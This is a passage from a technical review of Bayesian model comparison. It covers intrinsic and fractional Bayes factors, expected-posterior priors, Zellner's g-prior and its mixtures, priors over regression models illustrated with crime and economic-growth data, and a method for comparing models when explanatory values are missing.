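If σ is also unknown, a minimal training sample is two different readings. The arithmetic version then corresponds to a prior on the bias whose density is always within 15 per cent of that of Jeffreys's Cauchy prior. This strongly supports the method, because Jeffreys reached his prior by an unrelated argument.

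O'Hagan objected that the intrinsic Bayes factor depends on more than the average, although the average contains all the information about the bias when σ is known. If the 100 readings still averaged 0.3 but had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the arithmetic version would fall from 6.2 to 4.0. Berger and Pericchi replied that such scattered readings should make the laboratory doubt the assumed variance, and that a method sensitive to the scatter may do better when neither model is right. This is a reasonable defence, but for someone with a fixed prior, the scatter would not change the Bayes factor unless they changed the model.

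The arithmetic version is also reliable only when one model is a special case of the other. When the models are not nested, it can favour whichever one goes in the numerator. Among several models, the Bayes factor of A against C may differ from the product of the Bayes factors of A against B and B against C. Comparing every model with one that contains them all restores consistency.

### Using a fraction of the likelihood

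O'Hagan, who also developed the SHELF procedure for eliciting priors, proposed the fractional Bayes factor in 1995. Instead of choosing particular readings for training, it uses a fraction b of the information in all of them, by raising the likelihood to the power b. The remaining power, 1 − b, compares the models. For each model, the analyst divides the integral of the prior times the likelihood by the integral of the prior times the likelihood to the power b. The constant c appears in both integrals and cancels. For the balance, the ratio of the two models' results is

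fractional Bayes factor = √b × exp[(1 − b)z²/2].

The usual choice of b is the size of a minimal training sample divided by n. Here b = 1/100, and the result is 0.1 × exp(4.455) = 8.6. For the four readings, the result is 2.2. The two powers of the likelihood sum to 1, so the method counts no information twice. It also needs no averaging over training samples.

In this example the fractional Bayes factor equals the Bayes factor from a normal prior with mean 0 and variance (1/b − 1)/n, so choosing b is the same as choosing τ. With b = 1/n the variance is 1 − 1/n, and the prior contains about as much information as one reading. The same idea motivates a common choice of the g-prior for regression. If b were fixed at 1/10, the variance would be 9/n and the prior would concentrate around zero as the sample grew, which is hard to defend as anybody's opinion.

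The match is less exact in other problems. If σ is unknown, the fractional Bayes factor corresponds to Jeffreys's Cauchy prior multiplied by √π, or 1.77, which raises the evidence for a bias by 77 per cent. The fractional Bayes factor can also fail completely. Suppose the laboratory weighs many different objects twice each to test whether σ² equals the manufacturer's stated value, when it is really twice that. With any fixed fraction, the posterior probability of the wrong model tends to 1 as the number of objects grows. The likelihood contains only two readings' worth of information about each mass but much more about σ, and a single fraction cannot suit both. The arithmetic intrinsic Bayes factor works in this case, and so does a fractional version with separate fractions for the masses and for σ.

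### Imaginary data and a real prior

Expected-posterior priors, which José Pérez and James Berger developed around 2000, keep the idea of training but use imaginary readings. The analyst imagines a minimal training sample x*, works out the posterior it would give under each model, and averages these posteriors over a distribution m* for the imaginary data:

π*(θ) = ∫ p(θ | x*) m*(x*) dx*.

A natural choice for m* is the prior predictive distribution of the simplest model. For the balance, an imaginary reading x* under M₀ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Given x*, the posterior for the bias is normal with mean x* and variance 1. Averaging this posterior over m* adds the variances, so π* is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. This is the same as the intrinsic prior, and Consonni and colleagues show that the two priors coincide whenever the simplest model is nested in the other. The Bayes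 factor is 2.0 for the four readings and 6.2 for the 100.

With this m*, the method uses the real data only once and gives a Bayes factor from an actual proper prior, which anyone can inspect and criticise. Sometimes m* is improper because the simplest model has a parameter with an improper prior, but its constant then appears in the priors of all the models and cancels in the Bayes factor.

The analyst can also take m* from the observed readings, but this again uses the data twice. For the four readings, π* is then an average of four normal distributions centred at 0.2, 1.4, 0.7 and 1.7. The Bayes factor rises from 2.0 to 2.9 because the prior has already shifted towards the data.

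In a regression, the analyst must also choose how many imaginary observations to use and what values of the explanatory variables to give them. Consonni and colleagues warn that the prior can be influential if the real sample is not much larger than the number of parameters. A variant called the power-expected-posterior prior reduces this influence by raising the likelihood of the imaginary data to a small power, so that even a large imaginary sample counts as about one observation.

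### How far the repairs agree

| Method | Four readings, z = 2 | 100 readings, z = 3 | Corresponding prior on the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal prior with τ = 1 | 2.2 | 8.6 | itself |
| Constant set by an imaginary zero | 3.7 | 9.0 | flat, improper |
| Arithmetic intrinsic Bayes factor | 2.2 | 6.2 | normal, variance 2, in large samples |
| Median intrinsic Bayes factor | 2.1 | 7.0 | approximate, total mass not 1 |
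| Fractional Bayes factor, b = 1/n | 2.2 | 8.6 | normal, variance 1 − 1/n, exactly |
| Expected-posterior prior | 2.0 | 6.2 | normal, variance 2, exactly |

These differences are small compared with the factor of 950 between τ = 1 and τ = 1,000. The methods agree because nearly all of them give the bias about the same scale as the error in a single reading.

That scale is a convention rather than a fact about balances. Suppose a more precise procedure gave a single reading of 0.3 mg with a standard error of 0.1 mg. The likelihood for the bias would be the same as from the 100 readings, so a person with a fixed prior would reach the same Bayes factor. The expected-posterior prior would now have variance 0.02, and its Bayes factor would rise from 6.2 to 11.6. The fractional Bayes factor with b = 1/n would be 1, because the single reading would all be used for training. Like Jeffreys's rule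 for the faulty weights, these methods let the prior depend on how the laboratory collects its data.

Other statisticians keep the improper prior and give up the Bayes factor. The Bayes factor compares the logarithms of the marginal likelihoods, and Philip Dawid and Monica Musio replace the logarithm with another proper scoring rule that does not depend on the prior's arbitrary constant. One such rule, the Hyvärinen score, uses only the slope and curvature of the log marginal likelihood as the data vary. If we apply it to all the balance readings at once, with a flat prior on the bias, it selects the model with a bias whenever z² is greater than 2, as it is when z = 3. But if there is no bias, it selects the wrong model in 16 per cent of experiments, however many readings the laboratory takes. According to Consonni and colleagues, Dawid and Musio show that a suitable way of applying such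 scores typically finds the true model as the data accumulate. Robert points out that the size of a difference in scores is hard to interpret. The difference is not a ratio of probabilities, so it cannot turn prior odds between models into posterior odds or supply the weights for averaging their predictions.

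## The g-prior, the benchmark prior and the probabilities of models

The repairs for the balance give one parameter a prior about as wide as the error in a single reading. Regression needs such a prior for many models at once. Including or excluding each of k candidate variables gives 2ᵏ models, and each model needs a prior on its slopes and a prior probability. Ten candidates give 1,024 models and 41 give 2.2 trillion, so analysts use rules to set both the slope priors and the model probabilities.

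### Zellner's g-prior

In 1986 the economist Arnold Zellner proposed a prior on the slopes that leaves only one number to choose. Let Z be the table of a model's explanatory variables, with one row per observation and one column per variable, after subtracting each column's average. If the random error has standard deviation σ, the least-squares estimates of the slopes have covariance σ²(Z′Z)⁻¹. Given σ, the g-prior on the slopes is

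normal with mean 0 and covariance g σ²(Z′Z)⁻¹.

With the g-prior, the analyst does not have to supply any correlations, the part of the prior that meant little to Garthwaite and Dickey's chemist. If someone changes the units of a variable, the prior on its slope adjusts and the Bayes factors stay the same. For a single variable with standard deviation s, the prior standard deviation of the slope is σ√(g/n)/s. If g = n, this is σ/s, so moving the variable by one standard deviation typically changes the outcome by about as much as the random error does.

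Steel explains that the g-prior can also be read as the posterior from a flat prior on the slopes and an imaginary earlier experiment. That experiment has the same explanatory variables as the real one, but every outcome is exactly zero and the error variance is gσ² instead of σ². The imaginary sample has 1/g of the weight of the real one, so the posterior mean of the slopes is g/(1 + g) times the least-squares estimate. With g = n, the prior contains as much information as one real observation, so statisticians call this choice the unit information prior.

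Suppose a model has q variables and n observations, and accounts for a share R² of the variation in the outcome when fitted by least squares. With improper priors on the intercept and σ, its Bayes factor against the model with only an intercept is

(1 + g)^((n−1−q)/2) / [1 + g(1 − R²)]^((n−1)/2).

This is a reward for fit divided by a penalty for size. The reward is (1/u)^((n−1)/2), where u = [1 + g(1 − R²)]/(1 + g). When g is large, u is close to 1 − R², the share of the variation that the model leaves unexplained. The penalty is a factor of √(1 + g) for each variable in the model.

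Take 72 countries and a model of economic growth with three variables and an R² of 0.25. A conventional test would reject the hypothesis that none of the three matters, with a p-value of 0.0002. If the analyst picked the three variables from 41 candidates, two common rules for g are n, which gives 72, and k², which gives 1,681:

| | g = 72 | g = 1,681 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean as a share of the least-squares estimate | 0.986 | 0.999 |
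| Reward for fit | 23,200 | 27,100 |
| Penalty for three variables | 624 | 69,000 |
| Bayes factor for the three variables | 37 | 0.39 |

The slope estimates are nearly the same, but the odds change from 37 to 1 in favor of the variables to 2.5 to 1 against them. This is Bartlett's paradox again, with g measuring the width of the prior.

### The benchmark prior

The g-prior covers only the slopes. Fernández, Ley and Steel turned it into a complete default prior for regression in *Benchmark Priors for Bayesian Model Averaging* (2001). They began with proper priors on all the parameters, but the prior on σ contained a constant whose influence depended on the units of the outcome, and the Bayes factor also depended on a guess at the average outcome. They therefore gave σ the improper prior 1/σ and the intercept a constant density. Both parameters are common to all the models, so the arbitrary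 constants cancel in the Bayes factors. The slopes keep a proper g-prior.

That leaves g. Fernández and colleagues use the letter for the inverse quantity, the prior's precision relative to the sample's, so their g is 1/g here. They compared nine rules on simulated data in which they knew the true model, giving all models equal prior probability. In one set of simulations, five of 15 candidate variables affected the outcome. In another, none did. The table gives the average posterior probability of the true model over 100 data sets for three of the rules:

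| Variables that matter | Rule for g | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 15 | n | 0.013 | 0.058 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| 5 of 15 | k² = 225 | 0.030 | 0.096 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 5 of 15 | √(n/q) | 0.003 | 0.021 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| none | n | 0.032 | 0.072 | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| none | k² = 225 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| none | √(n/q) | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 0.007 | 0.16 |

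The small probabilities in the first column are less discouraging than they look, because there are 32,768 models and a probability of 0.013 is more than 400 times the prior probability. For every rule whose ratios the paper reports, the true model with five variables was also more probable than any other model in at least three-quarters of the data sets.

With g fixed at 225, more data eventually stop helping to rule out useless variables. Such a variable improves the fit a little by chance, and the resulting reward stays about the same size however large the sample is, so the penalty has to grow with n. The penalty per variable stays at 15 if g is 225, but reaches 316 if g = n and n is 100,000. In small samples, k² is larger than n and does better as the value of g. Among k useless, unrelated variables, the largest squared z-score is roughly 2 ln k when k is large, so the largest reward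 is about exp(ln k) = k, which a penalty of √(1 + k²) roughly cancels.

The rule g = √(n/q) was the best of the three when five variables mattered and the sample was large, but it failed badly when none did. It also forecast poorly. Fernández and colleagues scored forecasts by the average negative logarithm of the density given to new outcomes, so lower is better. In a harder simulation with 40 candidates, 20 of them relevant, and 100 observations, the median score at the setting with the lowest expected outcome was 2.47 for g = k², 2.56 for g = n and 3.80 for g = √(n/q), when a perfect forecast would score 2.11. They recommended the larger of the two safer values:

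g = max(n, k²).

This choice, together with the improper priors on the intercept and σ, is the benchmark prior.

They then applied it to data on crime rates in 47 US states in 1960, with 15 candidate variables. Since 47 is less than 15², g was 225. A random walk that adds or drops one variable at a time visited 2,465 of the 32,768 models, which together had an estimated 99.3 per cent of the posterior probability. The most probable model had only 3.6 per cent, but some variables were very likely to belong in the model. The probability that a variable belongs, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the models that contain it, was 99.8 per cent for income inequality, 95.5 per cent for average schooling and 78.9 per cent for the probability of imprisonment, but only 18 per cent for the average time served.

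These figures can mislead when variables are closely related. Police spending in 1960 had a probability of 65.8 per cent and police spending in 1959 had 38.1 per cent, but the two are so closely related that none of the 69 most probable models contained both. The best models usually include police spending for one year or the other, though the separate figures might make its inclusion seem doubtful.

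Adrian Raftery and colleagues had analysed the same data with a laboriously elicited prior. Seven of the eight most probable models under the benchmark prior were also among the ten best in their analysis. In 50 random splits of the data, the average over models forecast the held-out states better than the single best model 14 times and worse 8 times, with no clear difference in the other 28. Fernández and colleagues call this suggestive but not conclusive.

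### A perfect fit and finite evidence

With a fixed g, the Bayes factor for a slope stays bounded as R² approaches 1, although it should grow without limit. For five points and g = n = 5, it never exceeds 6^1.5, or 14.7, even if the points lie exactly on a sloping line. Liang, Paulo and colleagues (2008) studied this problem in *Mixtures of g Priors for Bayesian Variable Selection* and named it the information paradox.

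The paradox arises because the imaginary sample of zeros pulls the line towards the horizontal, so even when the fit is perfect, the formula treats a share 1/(1 + g) of the variation as unexplained. That share is one-sixth when g is 5. In large samples, the limit on the Bayes factor is too high to matter. For the 72 countries, three variables and g = 72, it is about 10⁶³. The paradox is a practical problem mainly when there are only a few more observations than variables.

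The remedy is to treat g as unknown and give it a prior. Jeffreys had already chosen a Cauchy prior for a single mean because its heavy tails avoid this behaviour, and in 1980 Zellner and Aloysius Siow extended the Cauchy prior to regression. A Cauchy distribution is a mixture of normal distributions with different variances, so their proposal is equivalent to a g-prior in which g itself has a particular distribution, an inverse gamma with parameters 1/2 and n/2. Liang and colleagues proposed another mixture, the hyper-g prior. With their constant a set to 3, its density is

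p(g) = ½ (1 + g)^(−3/2).

For the five points, averaging the Bayes factor over this density gives exactly 1/(2(1 − R²)), which has no upper limit:

| R² | Bayes factor with g = 5 | Bayes factor with the hyper-g prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 13.3 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 14.6 | 500 |
| 1 | 14.7 | infinite |

However, the hyper-g prior does not depend on the sample size, and half of its mass is on values of g below 3, so the penalty for a useless variable stays small. If no variable matters, the Bayes factor for a model with one variable tends to 1/2 as the sample grows, so the evidence against that variable levels off at 2 to 1. To fix this, Liang and colleagues also proposed the hyper-g/n prior, which puts the same density on g/n instead of g.

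Ley and Steel (2012), in *Mixtures of g-priors for Bayesian Model Averaging with Economic Applications*, compared these mixtures with several others. When none of 15 candidates mattered and every model size had equal prior probability, the median posterior probability of the true, empty model was:

| Prior on g | n = 50 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at n | 71% | 98% |
| Fixed at k² | 87% | 87% |
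| Zellner and Siow | 73% | 98% |
| Hyper-g, a = 3 | 9% | 9% |
| Hyper-g/n | 44% | 98% |
| Benchmark beta, c = 0.01 | 56% | 97% |

Ley and Steel proposed the benchmark beta prior, which gives the factor g/(1 + g) a beta distribution. The mean of this distribution is the value that the benchmark rule would fix for the factor, and a constant c controls the spread.

The "robust" prior of Bayarri and colleagues comes from their list of criteria for model comparison. Besides the matching condition that justifies improper priors on common parameters, the list requires that the true model's probability tend to 1 as data accumulate, and that a perfect fit give infinite evidence. In a regression with an intercept, their mixing density is proportional to (1 + g)^(−3/2), as in the hyper-g prior, but it starts at

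g = (n + 1)/(q + 1) − 1

instead of zero. For the 72 countries and three variables, g must exceed 17.25 and its median is 72. The resulting Bayes factor is 58, compared with 37 when g is fixed at 72. An exact formula exists, which saves a great deal of computing when there are thousands of models.

### A prior that depends on the design

A personal probability for a slope should not depend on how someone plans to measure it, but the g-prior depends on the design through Z. With g = n, a chemist who doubles the range of temperatures in an experiment halves the prior standard deviation for the effect of one degree, without having learnt anything about temperature. With g = k², the prior depends even on variables outside the model. Adding 15 more candidate variables to the crime data raises g from 225 to 900 and doubles the prior standard deviation of the effect of schooling. Jeffreys's rule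 had a similar fault when two inspectors with different plans tested the same weights.

Steel answers that a regression analysis conditions on the explanatory variables throughout, so a prior may depend on them without using the data twice. This is a good answer to the charge of double use, and it separates the g-prior from priors that analysts tune to the observed outcomes. It does not explain why an opinion about the effect of temperature should change with the range of the experiment. It also requires Z to be complete, which it is not when some explanatory values are missing.

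Bayarri and colleagues accept the dependence but limit it. One of their criteria is that the prior should converge to a fixed proper distribution as the sample grows. With g = n it does if the observations come from a stable population, because n(Z′Z)⁻¹ then approaches a fixed matrix. With g fixed at k², the prior instead concentrates around zero as n grows. They also prove that, among mixtures of normal priors of the kind they consider, only a covariance proportional to (Z′Z)⁻¹ gives a Bayes factor of 1 whenever the sample has just enough observations to estimate the model. The form of the g-prior therefore has a justification as a convention for comparing models, even though it may not represent anyone's opinion about the slopes.

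### Probabilities for the models

Besides the Bayes factors, the analyst needs a prior probability for each model, and the obvious choice is to make them all equal. With 10 candidate variables, each of the 1,024 models, including the one with no variables, gets probability 1/1,024. This is the same as tossing a fair coin to decide whether to include each variable, so the prior is not neutral about the number of variables. The expected number is 5, and the probability that it is 4, 5 or 6 is 0.66.

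Another rule gives equal probability to each model size and then divides it equally among the models of that size. The sizes run from 0 to 10, so the empty model gets 1/11. Each of the 10 models with one variable gets 1/110, and each of the 252 models with five variables gets 1/2,772. In general, a model with q of k variables has probability

q!(k − q)! / (k + 1)!.

The same formula results from giving every variable the same unknown probability w of being in the model, with a uniform prior on w. Savage's urn involves the same choice between two kinds of equality. With 10 variables, the empty model has probability 1/11 if all model sizes are equally likely and 1/1024 if all models are equally likely, a difference of a factor of 93.

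James Scott and James Berger explained in 2010 why giving every model size the same prior probability corrects for multiplicity, the problem that someone who tests many useless variables will find some that look useful. If all models are equally probable instead, the prior odds that a given variable belongs are 1 to 1 whether there are 10 candidates or 100. A Bayes factor of 20 for a one-variable model over the empty model then gives posterior odds of 20 to 1 in both cases. If all sizes are equally probable, the prior odds of a particular one-variable model over the empty one are 1 to k, where k is the number of candidates. The same Bayes factor then gives posterior odds of 2 to 1 with 10 candidates and 1 to 5 with 100.

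The correction works because the analyst learns about w from the data. Suppose the data have settled that one of 10 variables belongs in the model and nine do not. The probability that an eleventh belongs is then 2/12. If one of 100 belongs, the probability for the next is 2/102, or about 1 in 50. With w fixed at 1/2, it would remain 1/2 despite the 99 variables that do not belong. Steel reports that in Scott and Berger's analysis, adding useless candidates lowered the probabilities of variables, except when w was fixed.

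The prior uniform over size gives the model with all 10 variables probability 1/11, the same as the empty model, so it does not simply favor small models. The prior odds for adding a variable are 1 to 10 when the model is empty, 5 to 6 when it has four variables, and 10 to 1 when it has nine. The correction therefore penalizes middle-sized models most, since they are by far the most numerous.

The prior on the models can have a very large effect in small samples. In the 2001 simulations, with 15 irrelevant candidate variables, 50 observations and g = n, the true, empty model had an average posterior probability of 3 per cent. In the 2012 simulations, which used the same g and nearly the same set-up, its median posterior probability was 71 per cent. The main difference was that the 2012 prior on the models gave the empty model a probability of 1/16 instead of 1/32,768.

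The correction also matters when the number of candidate variables grows with the sample size n. *Posterior Model Consistency in Variable Selection as the Model Dimension Grows* (2015) shows that whether the true model's probability tends to 1 then depends on the prior over models as well as the prior over slopes. According to Steel, with g = n and equal model probabilities, the number of candidates must grow more slowly than the square root of n for the true model's probability to tend to 1. If all model sizes are equally probable, it can grow in proportion to n.

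Some analysts estimate w from the data instead of giving it a prior. Scott and Berger found that if the empty or full model has the highest marginal likelihood, the estimate of w is 0 or 1 and that model gets probability 1, however weak the evidence.

Neither rule deals with near-duplicate variables. Under equal model probabilities, a theory represented by one variable has a prior probability of 1/2 of entering the model, but a theory represented by two nearly identical variables, such as the two police budgets, has a probability of 3/4. Edward George proposed lowering the probabilities of sets of similar models to compensate. This requires deciding which variables stand for the same theory, a judgement that a formal rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

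### Which countries grow faster

Economists have tested these choices on data about why some countries grow faster than others, a question with many proposed explanations and few countries to test them on. One standard data set covers 72 countries and 41 candidate variables. Another, which Xavier Sala-i-Martin and colleagues published in 2004, covers 88 countries and 67 candidate variables.

Two early analyses of the larger data set seemed to show that the prior hardly matters. One followed the benchmark rule, with g = 67² = 4,489 and w = 1/2. The other, by Sala-i-Martin and colleagues, avoided stating a prior on the slopes but was close to using g = n = 88, and it set w to 7/67, so that the expected number of variables was 7. The conclusions were similar. Steel shows that this was a coincidence. The total penalty for one more variable is √(1 + g) times the prior odds against it, (1 − w)/w.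 The table gives this penalty for all four combinations. In brackets is the R² that an eight-variable model would need in order to match a seven-variable model with an R² of 0.75:

| | w = 1/2 | w = 7/67 |
|---|---|---|
| g = 88 | 9.4 (0.763) | 81 (0.775) |
| g = 4,489 | 67 (0.773) | 574 (0.784) |

The two published analyses have penalties of 67 and 81. The penalties of the other two combinations differ by a factor of 61, although each choice in them is just as easy to defend on its own. Leaving a prior unstated, as Sala-i-Martin and colleagues did, does not remove its influence.

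Giving w a prior of its own makes the results much less sensitive to the expected number of variables. Ley and Steel (2009) proposed a beta distribution for w that depends only on this number. Changing the number from 7 to half the candidates substantially changes the size of the models that the posterior supports when w is fixed, but has almost no effect under their prior.

The choice of g still matters. Ley and Steel calculated how well each value of g accounts for the data after averaging over everything else. In both growth data sets, the best-supported values were between about 15 and 50, far below the benchmark values of 1,681 and 4,489. The larger data set was several hundred times more probable with g fixed at n than with g fixed at k². Theo Eicher, Chris Papageorgiou and Adrian Raftery also favoured g = n when they compared default priors on growth data in 2011.

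On the larger data set, the priors that led to the highest values of g gave individual variables quite different probabilities than the other priors did, but forecasts for held-out countries were about equally accurate under all the priors. An economist who wants only a forecast can therefore worry less about g than one who wants to know whether a particular policy matters.

A large fixed g can also magnify small errors in the data. In 2010 Antonio Ciccone and Marek Jarociński repeated the growth analyses with three successive versions of the same international income statistics, and the probabilities of some variables changed substantially between versions. Martin Feldkircher and Stefan Zeugner found that using the same countries each time roughly halved the changes. They attributed much of the remaining instability to the benchmark value of g. For example, if two models of the 88 countries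 have the same number of variables and R² values of 0.75 and 0.775, the odds for the better-fitting one are 44 to 1 when g is 20 and 97 to 1 when g is 4,489. When Feldkircher and Zeugner gave g a hyper-g prior, the estimated values of g were smaller and the instability fell sharply.

A third data set, with 26 candidate variables for the wages of 1,190 men in the United States, again supported values of g between about 15 and 50. Zellner and Siow's mixture, whose typical values of g rise with n, fitted these data very poorly. So did an early version of the robust prior, because its lower limit for g was above the values that the data supported. Forecasts were almost identical under every prior, and a model with all 26 variables forecast about as well as an average over models.

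Ley and Steel recommend the hyper-g/n prior and the benchmark beta prior with c = 0.01, because neither did very badly in any of their tests. Yet the growth data supported hyper-g/n more strongly than the benchmark beta prior, by factors of 22 and 51.

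## Comparing models when values of a variable are missing

Every version of the g-prior needs a complete table of explanatory variables, because its covariance is gσ²(Z′Z)⁻¹ and a single missing value leaves Z′Z unknown. Suppose 100 people report their blood pressure and height, but 30 of them leave out their weight. The prior on the slope for weight depends on how much weight varies among all 100 people, which the analyst does not know.

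Many analysts delete the incomplete rows. They must then delete them for every model, even models that leave out weight, because a marginal likelihood for 70 blood pressures is not comparable with one for 100. This discards 30 reported blood pressures and 30 reported heights. The loss grows quickly with the number of variables. If each of ten variables independently has a 10 per cent chance of being missing, only about 35 per cent of the rows are complete.

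García-Donato and colleagues' method, which keeps the incomplete rows, appeared in *Bayesian Analysis* in December 2025 with comments by other statisticians.

### Imputing first and averaging afterwards

The best-known way to keep incomplete rows is multiple imputation, which follows rules due to the statistician Donald Rubin. The analyst fills the gaps several times with draws from a predictive distribution, analyses each completed table as if it were real, and averages the results. For the probability of a model M, the averaging rule is

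p(M | observed) = ∫ p(M | observed, missing) p(missing | observed) d(missing).

This identity is exact, but it needs the right distribution for the missing values, which is

p(missing | observed) = Σₖ p(missing | observed, Mₖ) p(Mₖ | observed).

The model probabilities the analyst wants therefore appear on both sides. In practice people impute from a single model, sometimes without noticing. An analyst who imputes the laboratory balance's lost fifth reading from M₀ and averages the results gets a probability of 0.61 for a bias. Imputing from M₁ gives 0.72. The correct answer, 0.69, requires imputing from a mixture of the two.

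Iteration can solve this problem. If the analyst starts with a probability of 0.5 for a bias, imputes from the corresponding mixture and averages, the probability becomes 0.67. Repeating the step with 0.67 gives 0.69, and further steps do not change it. In 2005 Yang, Belin and Boscardin proposed a random version of this for regression, Simultaneously Impute And Select (SIAS), which alternates between drawing a model given the completed table and drawing the missing values given the model. García-Donato and colleagues suspect, but do not prove, that the procedure moves poorly among models because each model has its own parameters and the model keeps changing.

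Their own method avoids the circle by applying Bayes' theorem directly to the observed data, which requires only each model's marginal likelihood for those data. For the balance, this means ignoring the lost reading and using the other four. The marginal likelihood is harder to compute when explanatory variables have missing values.

### When the pattern of gaps drops out

The pattern of gaps drops out of the comparison if values are missing at random and the prior on ψ, the parameters that govern the gaps, is independent of the other priors. The reason is that the marginal likelihood of model M is then

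[∫ p(gaps | observed, ψ) p(ψ) dψ] × p(observed | M).

The first factor is the same for every model, so it cancels from the Bayes factors. Statisticians call such missingness ignorable, because the analyst doesn't need to model why values are missing or choose a prior for ψ. Missing outcomes also drop out of the likelihood, because the density of an unobserved outcome integrates to 1. A person who reports height and weight but no blood pressure still adds information about how height and weight vary together.

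The cancellation fails if the probability that a value is missing depends on the value itself, because the first factor then stays inside the integral over that value. If the balance never prints a reading above 2 milligrams, a blank fifth slip has probability 2.3 per cent under M₀ and 13.7 per cent under M₁, so the blank multiplies the Bayes factor for a bias by 6. This raises the probability of a bias to 0.93, compared with 0.69 if the analyst treats the gap as ignorable.

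### The imputation g-prior

García-Donato and colleagues treat the explanatory variables as random and give them a distribution, which in their experiments is a joint normal with mean μ and covariance Σ. The distribution includes every recorded variable, even those in none of the competing models. For example, waist size might not be a candidate for explaining blood pressure, but it helps predict a missing weight.

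They then build the prior on the slopes from Σ instead of from the table. For a model that includes the variables γ, the imputation g-prior is

normal with mean 0 and covariance g′ σ² (Σ_γγ)⁻¹,

where Σ_γγ is the part of Σ that concerns those variables. The default is g′ = 1. The ordinary g-prior with g = n has covariance σ²(Z′Z/n)⁻¹, and Z′Z/n is the covariance of the variables in the sample. The new prior replaces it with the covariance in the population, which exists whether or not the sample has gaps. If weight has a standard deviation of 12 kg in the population and the random error in blood pressure is 10 mmHg, the prior standard deviation of the slope is 10/12, or 0.83 mmHg per kilogram, for any sample size.

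The intercept needs a similar change. When values are missing, the sample mean that analysts normally subtract from each variable is unknown, so García-Donato and colleagues subtract the population mean μ instead. The average Fisher information for the intercept, the slopes and σ then splits into separate blocks, which is Jeffreys's condition for treating the intercept and σ as common parameters. The block for the slopes is nΣ_γγ/σ², and the covariance of the new prior is n times its inverse.

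Clyde suggests that people who object to g-priors on philosophical grounds may find this prior more acceptable, because it depends on a population and not on a particular design or sample size. This helps with surveys, since two researchers who sample the same population, one with 100 people and the other with 10,000, have the same prior given Σ. But in an experiment, somebody chooses the values of the explanatory variables, so there is no population for Σ to describe. The new prior does not help the chemist, who still has no reason to change an opinion about the effect of one degree after doubling the range of temperatures.

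The new prior also keeps the old one's information paradox, in which a perfect fit gives only limited evidence. Pericchi asked whether fixing g′ at 1 would bring this back, and it does. For five complete points that lie exactly on a sloping line, the Bayes factor for the slope is 12.4, compared with 14.7 under the ordinary g-prior with g = 5. The figures differ because the new method averages over the uncertainty about Σ even when no values are missing. A prior on g′ would be the natural remedy, but Egidi worked out the Bayes factor for the hyper-g prior and found that it needs numerical integration.

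### The marginal likelihood as an average

Given a completed table and a value of Σ, the marginal likelihood of the outcomes has an exact formula. García-Donato and colleagues prove that the marginal likelihood of the observed data is, apart from a factor common to all models, the average of this formula over the possible completions:

p(observed | M) ∝ ∫ p(y | completed table, μ, Σ, M) p(missing values, μ, Σ | observed explanatory variables) d(missing values, μ, Σ).

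A computer approximates the average in three steps, which it repeats many times:

1. Draw μ and Σ from their posterior given the observed explanatory variables.
2. Fill each gap with a draw from the normal distribution, given μ, Σ and the observed values in the same row.
3. Calculate the marginal likelihood of the observed outcomes for the completed table.

The marginal likelihood of the model is the average of the results from step 3. The model with no explanatory variables gives the same result for every completion, so the Bayes factor against it is also an average, of one Bayes factor per completion. For a model with one variable and g′ = 1, the Bayes factor for one completion is

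(1 + S/s²)^(−1/2) × [1 − r² S/(S + s²)]^(−(n−1)/2).

Here s² is the variance drawn in step 1, S is the sum of squared deviations of the completed variable from its average, and r is the completed variable's correlation with the outcome. With 100 rows and S equal to 100s², the Bayes factor is 10 for a completion with r = 0.3 and 508 for one with r = 0.4.

If those were the only two completions, the method would average the Bayes factors to get 259. With even prior odds, the variable would then have a probability of 99.6 per cent. Someone who imputed first would average the two probabilities, 91.0 and 99.8 per cent, and get 95.4 per cent. Averaging the probabilities gives both completions equal weight, whereas averaging the Bayes factors gives the second about 50 times the weight of the first, because the observed outcomes are about 50 times as probable under it.

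Clyde notes that the method seems to draw new values for the missing data for each model, and expects that using the same values for all models would reduce the random error in the comparison.

### Which priors stay improper

García-Donato and colleagues use the improper prior 1/σ for the intercept and σ, and an improper reference prior for the normal distribution for μ and Σ. The intercept and σ appear in every model, so the arbitrary constant in their prior cancels, as it does under the benchmark prior. The prior on μ and Σ is also harmless because it affects the marginal likelihood through the density of the observed explanatory variables, which is the same in every model, and through the posterior for μ and Σ, where its constant cancels.

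This works only if there are enough observed values of the explanatory variables to make the posterior for μ and Σ proper, so the data must include the minimum sample that the Novick and Hall rule required. When Arnold and Ly reran one of the experiments on a growing data set with ten explanatory variables, they could not start before the nineteenth row because the imputation method needed a minimum amount of data.

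The slopes still need a proper prior, unless the models contain the same explanatory variables and differ only in the distribution of the errors. In that case the slopes are common parameters too, and every prior can stay improper. García-Donato and colleagues tested this on simulated sales figures for 100 markets, with between 30 and 70 per cent of the radio advertising budgets missing. Imputation and deletion both identified the correct error distribution, but deletion gave weaker and more variable evidence. Steel and Zens point out that if one model has normal errors and the other has a single multivariate t distribution for all the errors, the Bayes factor under these priors does not depend on the data. The comparison works if the errors have independent t distributions.

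### Leaving out the response

Thomadakis and Ntzoufras object that steps 1 and 2 ignore the outcome. If the chance that an explanatory variable is missing depends on the outcome, its observed values are not typical of all its values, and imputations based on them alone are biased.

Imputing missing values without using the outcome can bias estimates, as simulated data sets of 100 rows show. Two explanatory variables, X₁ and X₂, are correlated, and the outcome is 0.8 X₁ plus a random error with variance 1. X₁ is missing in 46 per cent of rows, more often when the outcome is high. The true mean of X₁ is 0. The average estimate of that mean is −0.59 when the missing values are imputed from X₂ alone, and −0.001 when they are imputed from both X₂ and the outcome.

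The figures are right, but they describe the draws from step 2 before step 3 weights them. Suppose a row has an outcome of 2 and no value for X₁, and ignore X₂ for simplicity. Step 2 draws X₁ from its overall distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. Step 3 weights each draw by the density of the outcome given that draw. The weighted draws have mean 1.48 and standard deviation 0.96, exactly the distribution that an imputation using the outcome would draw from. The weights correct the estimated mean in the same way. If a draw of μ is too low, it produces low values of X₁ that fit the high outcomes in those rows badly, so that draw of μ gets little weight.

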